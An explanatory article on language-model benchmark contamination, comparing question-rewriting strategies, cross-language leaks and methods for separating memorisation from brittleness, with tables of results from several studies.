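Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on the English MMLU items after training on a Chinese translation of them. The MMLU models were trained on the items 16 times, far more often than in most accidental leaks, so these figures show a possible effect of contamination rather than a typical one. The comparison is also slightly uneven on MMLU and GSM8K, because the models not trained on the test items had five worked examples in the prompt and the trained ones had none.

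In this experiment, the model trained on reworded test questions and was then tested on the originals. The situation is reversed when an evaluator rewrites a leaked benchmark, because the model trained on the original questions and is tested on reworded ones.

### An experiment with 20 rewriting strategies

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested this reverse case. They ran three contamination tests on 14 open models and dropped the four that failed at least one test on at least one benchmark, which left ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places.

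They then contaminated each model with each benchmark in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. The models saw each item three times either way, so the difference was the added instruction examples.

GPT-4o rewrote the questions using 20 strategies. Eleven made a single change that preserved the meaning, such as typos, synonyms, translation or shuffled options, and five combined several of these. The other four changed the meaning to produce new questions based on the old ones.

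Earlier studies had judged such strategies by average accuracy. Sun and colleagues compare results item by item. Let $R(M, D)$ be the list of results (1 or 0) of a clean model $M$ on the $n$ items of benchmark $D$. Let $D^S$ be the benchmark after rewriting with strategy $S$, and $M^D$ the model after training on the original benchmark. The share of items on which two lists $x$ and $y$ differ is

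$$H(x, y) = \frac{|x_1 - y_1| + \dots + |x_n - y_n|}{n}$$

The two measures are then

$$\text{Fidelity}(S) = 1 - H\big(R(M, D),\, R(M, D^S)\big)$$

$$\text{Resistance}(S) = 1 - H\big(R(M, D^S),\, R(M^D, D^S)\big)$$

Fidelity is the share of items on which the clean model gets the same result before and after the rewrite. Contamination resistance is the share of rewritten items on which the model gets the same result whether or not it trained on the originals. Either is easy to achieve alone. Leaving the benchmark untouched gives a fidelity of 1, and replacing its mathematics problems with history questions would give high contamination resistance.

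These are the averages over the ten models on MMLU:

| Rewrite | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| New syntax | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Added context, new syntax, synonyms and reworded options | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
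| The same, plus an extra wrong option and shuffling | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |

Adding typos barely reduced the effect of contamination. Under mild contamination, training on the leaked data changed the results on 11.8% of the original questions and 11.7% of the misspelled ones. The heaviest rewrite reduced this to 9.9%, but it also changed the clean models' results on 31.4% of the items.

Results on the other benchmarks were no more encouraging. On GSM8K, the best strategy raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.748 to 0.768. On ARC-Challenge, the heaviest rewrite had a resistance of 0.921, slightly below the 0.923 without rewriting. No strategy was significantly more resistant than the original version on all five benchmarks, and none combined high fidelity with high resistance.

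### What the two measures leave out

Memorisation explains only part of why resistance falls below 1. On MMLU, mild contamination raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points while changing 11.8% of the results, so about 9.4% of the items must have gone from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. Memorising correct answers should not turn right answers into wrong ones, so those changes are probably a general effect of the extra training. By the same calculation, more than a quarter of the changed results on GSM8K went from right to wrong.

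Some of the gains may come from the 20,000 unrelated examples that the mild recipe also includes. Training a model on those examples alone would show how many results change without any leak. Subtracting that number would give a fairer measure of how much memorization each rewrite removes.

Fidelity is also ambiguous, because 1 minus fidelity is the clean model's flip rate. Sun and colleagues attribute a high flip rate to the rewrite, whereas a study of brittleness would attribute it to the model. The heaviest rewrite did damage some questions, including the one about the voting age, but a brittle model would also flip on a valid variant, so only checking the variants can distinguish the two causes.

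### Why translation worked on RepliQA

Translating the questions did not help against contamination on MMLU but was very effective on RepliQA. Under mild contamination, resistance on RepliQA rose from 0.709 without a rewrite to 0.954 in French and 0.966 in Chinese. Under intensive contamination, resistance stayed about as high with translation, compared with 0.597 for the original questions.

A likely reason is that the answers were invented. A model that has seen an English sentence about a fictional person three times has no other source for the answer, and it may not connect that sentence with a question in Chinese. MMLU questions cover real subjects that appear in many of the model's training texts, and the options include an answer it may recognise.

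The fidelity of 0.962 for the Chinese version is much less impressive. RepliQA's facts are invented, so the clean models answered only a few per cent of the questions correctly. If a model gets 3% of the original questions right, a rewrite that makes every question unanswerable will still have a fidelity of 0.97. It will also have a resistance of 1 if the contaminated model fails every question.

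Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, noticed this problem in a related setting. They study methods that leave the questions alone and try to suppress memorised answers while the model writes its response. A method that makes the model fail everything will look good on all the questions the clean model could not solve. Their remedy is to sort the questions into groups by the clean model's chance of success. If $p(q)$ is the clean model's chance on question $q$, $p'(q)$ the treated model's chance, and $D_1, \dots, D_B$ the non-empty groups, they calculate

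$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{q \in D_b} |p'(q) - p(q)|$$

Each group has the same weight, however many questions it contains, and fidelity could be corrected in the same way. Suppose a clean model gets 30 of 1,000 questions right, but fails all 1,000 once they are rewritten. Agreement is 100% on the 970 questions it originally failed and 0% on the other 30, so the average of the two groups is 50%, whereas agreement over all the questions is 97%.

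Hou and colleagues also estimate each chance of success from repeated responses. They take absolute values before averaging so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

### New questions from old ones

The four meaning-altering strategies gave significantly higher resistance than no rewrite on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them. These are the MMLU results:

| New question | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
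|---|---|---|---|
| Similar style, different concept | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Recall of a related fact or idea | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| Application to a practical problem | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Analysis of how concepts are related | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Resistance was 0.971, meaning that training on the originals changed only 2.9% of the results on the new questions. This is not much more than the 2.4% of MMLU items that models stopped answering correctly after training. These strategies seem to remove most of the advantage from the leak.

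The low fidelity is less of an objection here, because there is no reason to expect the same result on a different question. A model that scores 70% on two unrelated tests would get the same result on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the paired items by chance, and a fidelity of 0.66 is not far above that. The rewritten questions are better judged as a newly written test would be, by whether they are sound and cover the same field at a similar level.

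The examples raise doubts about whether the rewritten questions meet those standards. One original question asks what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce when they react. The analysis version asks how the products compare with those of other acid-base reactions, which is harder and vaguer. The language model that writes a new question also supplies its answer. In one case, it turned a question about everyday moral judgements into one about the philosophical definition of moral wrong, and a human expert disagreed with the model's answer.

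### How closely fine-tuning resembles a real leak

All these experiments add the leaked text through further training at the end, when it may affect the model more than it would have early in training. The leaked text also makes up a large share of the training material. Even in the mild recipe used by Sun and colleagues, three copies of 1,000 MMLU questions make up about 13% of it. In a real training run, the same questions would be a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens.

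But real leaks can also be worse than simulated ones. A popular benchmark may appear on hundreds of websites, with worked solutions, discussions and translations. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies from the training data leaves such material in place. A model trained on a question in ten different wordings may depend less on any one of them, which would make rewriting even less effective than in the experiment.

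The supposedly clean models may also have been partly contaminated. They passed three tests, including one that checks for unusual confidence in the test items and one that checks whether the model can fill in a missing option, but later work found that such tests often miss leaks in another language. If a model had already trained on some of the items, training on them again would change fewer results, and the resistance scores would be too high.

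The experiment is therefore better evidence about which rewrites work than about how much memorization remains in a commercial model. The strategies that did well under mild contamination also did well under intensive contamination, so their ranking does not seem to depend much on how severe the contamination is.

### Leaks that cross languages

A benchmark can leak in one language and raise scores in another. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two models on translations of three English tests, using one of seven languages at a time, and then gave the models the English originals. For LLaMA3-8B, the effect varied widely:

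| Language of the leak | MMLU in English | MathQA in English |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 63.8% | 42.0% |
| German | 65.3% | 88.2% |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 84.1% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 81.7% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 94.0% |
| English | 98.0% | 97.8% |

On MMLU, the Spanish leak gave the model about half the advantage of a direct English leak, while the German one gave it only 4%. Yao and colleagues suggest that European languages carry over better to English because they share more word fragments or concepts with it, but the weak German result doesn't fit that explanation. LLaMA3-8B made the translations itself, so their quality may also have varied. On ARC-Challenge, some leaks even lowered the English score.

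MathQA gained much more, probably because numbers look the same in every language. A model can link a set of numbers to an answer without relying on the words around them.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, repeated the idea with Arabic, which has a different script. They trained four small models on English questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items in Arabic. All four models' English MMLU scores rose with each increase in exposure. From no exposure to full exposure, Mistral-7B went from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama-3.2-1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, and Qwen3-1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. Results on XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage, were mixed.

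The amount of training grew with the amount of leaked test data, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Gemma-3-1B rose from 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 28.4%, and could have learned little more than the format. Training on an equal number of Arabic questions from outside the test would show how much of the improvement comes from practice alone.

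One probe for contamination checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the words of the test items. On MMLU it scored between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. An English-only check could therefore miss a model that had trained on the whole test in Arabic. Abbas and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers in English, Arabic and French, because unusually consistent answers may come from memorization. They consider this a clue rather than proof, since a model that knows the material well would also be consistent.

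The RepliQA result shows that translating a test can keep a model from using what it memorized, but these results show that models can often use memorized material in another language. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, because LLaMA3-8B was deliberately overfitted to its translations. Evaluators can't assume that translating a leaked test removes the effect of the leak, particularly if the answers are numbers.

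### From a lower score to a claim of memorisation

In his paraphrase test, Navarro Carranza gave two 7-billion-parameter models about 300 questions from each of two science tests, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, so neither benefited from its own phrasing. Accuracy fell by 10 points for Mistral on ARC-Easy and by 6 or 7 points in the other three cases.

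He concludes that high scores may partly reflect memorisation or a reliance on surface patterns. He is right to be cautious, because he did not check for contamination or test a model known to be uncontaminated, and a few of the paraphrases he read had added or lost information. Memorisation, reliance on surface patterns and altered questions could each produce drops of this size.

Sun and colleagues' results make each of them plausible. Even models that passed the study's contamination tests changed their results on about 9% of ARC-Challenge questions when synonyms replaced some words. On the other hand, Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of one of Navarro Carranza's two models, failed those tests for ARC-Challenge.

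Comparing a contaminated model with a clean one can separate memory from brittleness. The simplest case is an experiment that tests the same model before and after a deliberate leak (the figures are invented):

| | Original questions | Reworded questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| After the leak | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 3 points | 7 points |

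The clean model loses 5 points on the reworded questions, which must come from brittleness or from variants that are harder or faulty. The contaminated model loses 12, which is 7 more. Rewording therefore removed 7 of the 10 points it gained from the leak, and the other 3 remain as its lead over the clean model on the reworded questions.

In general, let $A$ be accuracy, with $s$ for the suspect model, $c$ for the clean one, $o$ for the original questions and $r$ for the reworded ones. Then

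$$\underbrace{A_{s,o} - A_{c,o}}_{\text{total advantage}} = \underbrace{(A_{s,o} - A_{s,r}) - (A_{c,o} - A_{c,r})}_{\text{removed by rewording}} + \underbrace{(A_{s,r} - A_{c,r})}_{\text{left after rewording}}$$

Simpler comparisons are misleading. Looking only at the contaminated model, one would attribute all 12 points to memory. Comparing its score on the reworded questions (78%) with the clean model's original score (80%) would suggest that rewording had removed the whole advantage, because brittleness hides the part that survived.

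Nobody outside the company has a copy of a commercial model from before the leak, so the clean model has to be a different one. The 3 points might then reflect greater ability rather than surviving memory. The 7 points are informative only if the two models would be equally brittle without the leak. An evaluator should therefore use several clean models. If their drops range from 2 to 11 points, a drop of 12 in the suspect model is weak evidence of memorisation.

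If no suitable clean model exists, the evaluator can use clean questions instead. They write new questions of the same type and difficulty, reword them in the same way as the old ones, and test the suspect model on both sets before and after rewording. If accuracy fell by 12 points on the old questions and 5 on the new ones, that would suggest the model had memorized some of the old ones. Because the same model answers both sets, differences in brittleness between models don't matter. But the new questions must not have appeared in the model's training data, and the rewording must change the difficulty of both sets equally.

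Yao and colleagues instead make the questions easier by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions from the same test. The planet question might then offer "Mercury", "Abraham Lincoln", "photosynthesis" and "1789". A model that understands the question should do better because most of the options make no sense, but one that has memorised all four as correct answers may choose the wrong one. A lower score on these versions is harder to attribute to difficulty, although a brittle model could also score lower because the set of options is odd.

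An unchanged score doesn't rule out memorization either, especially if the leak included paraphrases, as it did in the experiment with Llama 2. Privately held or freshly generated questions avoid this problem as long as they stay out of training data.

### When the rewrites become training targets

Once a transformation is public, developers can apply it to the leaked questions and train on the results. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes a slower process in which researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, so their methods gradually come to fit it, even if no model trains on its questions.

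The closest direct evidence comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They generated new versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in the form of stories, and trained Olmo 3 on them. The model's accuracy on the original puzzles in the other half rose from 66.0% to 86.2%. Training on exact copies of the first half gave almost the same result, 87.3%.

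The model had evidently learned something about how MuSR puzzles work, but its score on a set of detective puzzles barely changed, which suggests that it had not become better at reasoning in general. This is weak evidence, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge, because the model was close to guessing on those puzzles both before and after training. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may have contributed to the gain.

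They also tried a smaller dose, in which 500 of 10,000 training examples were new versions of MuSR puzzles, four for each of 125 puzzles. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than models trained without the new versions. They based the dose on how often they had found equivalents of a given programming problem in Olmo 3's training data. But because they leaked half the benchmark at once, 5% of the examples were MuSR puzzles, which is a lot for an accidental leak.

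Training on variants doesn't always improve accuracy. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on paraphrased versions barely changed accuracy on the unseen half. Training on versions that were also shuffled and given new categories lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 28.4%. Variants that differ enough from the original may teach the model little that helps on the test.

Filtering the training data is a weak defence against contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the filters that several developers have described, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they had found for two programming benchmarks.

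In their taxonomy, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing names and numbers or generating new items from a published program when a model has learned the pattern of a test rather than its items. The MuSR results suggest that this protection weakens once the program's output enters training data. This problem affects their reporting procedure less. The evaluator chooses the transformations before scoring, then reports the results on the original and transformed items with confidence intervals. Angulo and colleagues treat a difference larger than chance would explain as evidence of a learned pattern, but not as proof.

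Training on a transformation can be legitimate. A developer who adds typos to ordinary training text may produce a model that copes better with misspelled messages, which is what users want. The model's score on misspelled questions is misleading only if people take it as evidence of how the model handles kinds of noise it was not trained on.

An evaluator can check whether a model has adapted to a public transformation by keeping another one private. Suppose that two typo generators, one public and one private, each lower older models' scores by about five points. If a new model loses one point with the public generator and five with the private one, it has probably adapted to the public one. If it loses one point with both, its tolerance of typos is more likely to be real. The private generator stops being useful once developers can study enough of its output, so the evaluator will eventually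 have to replace it.
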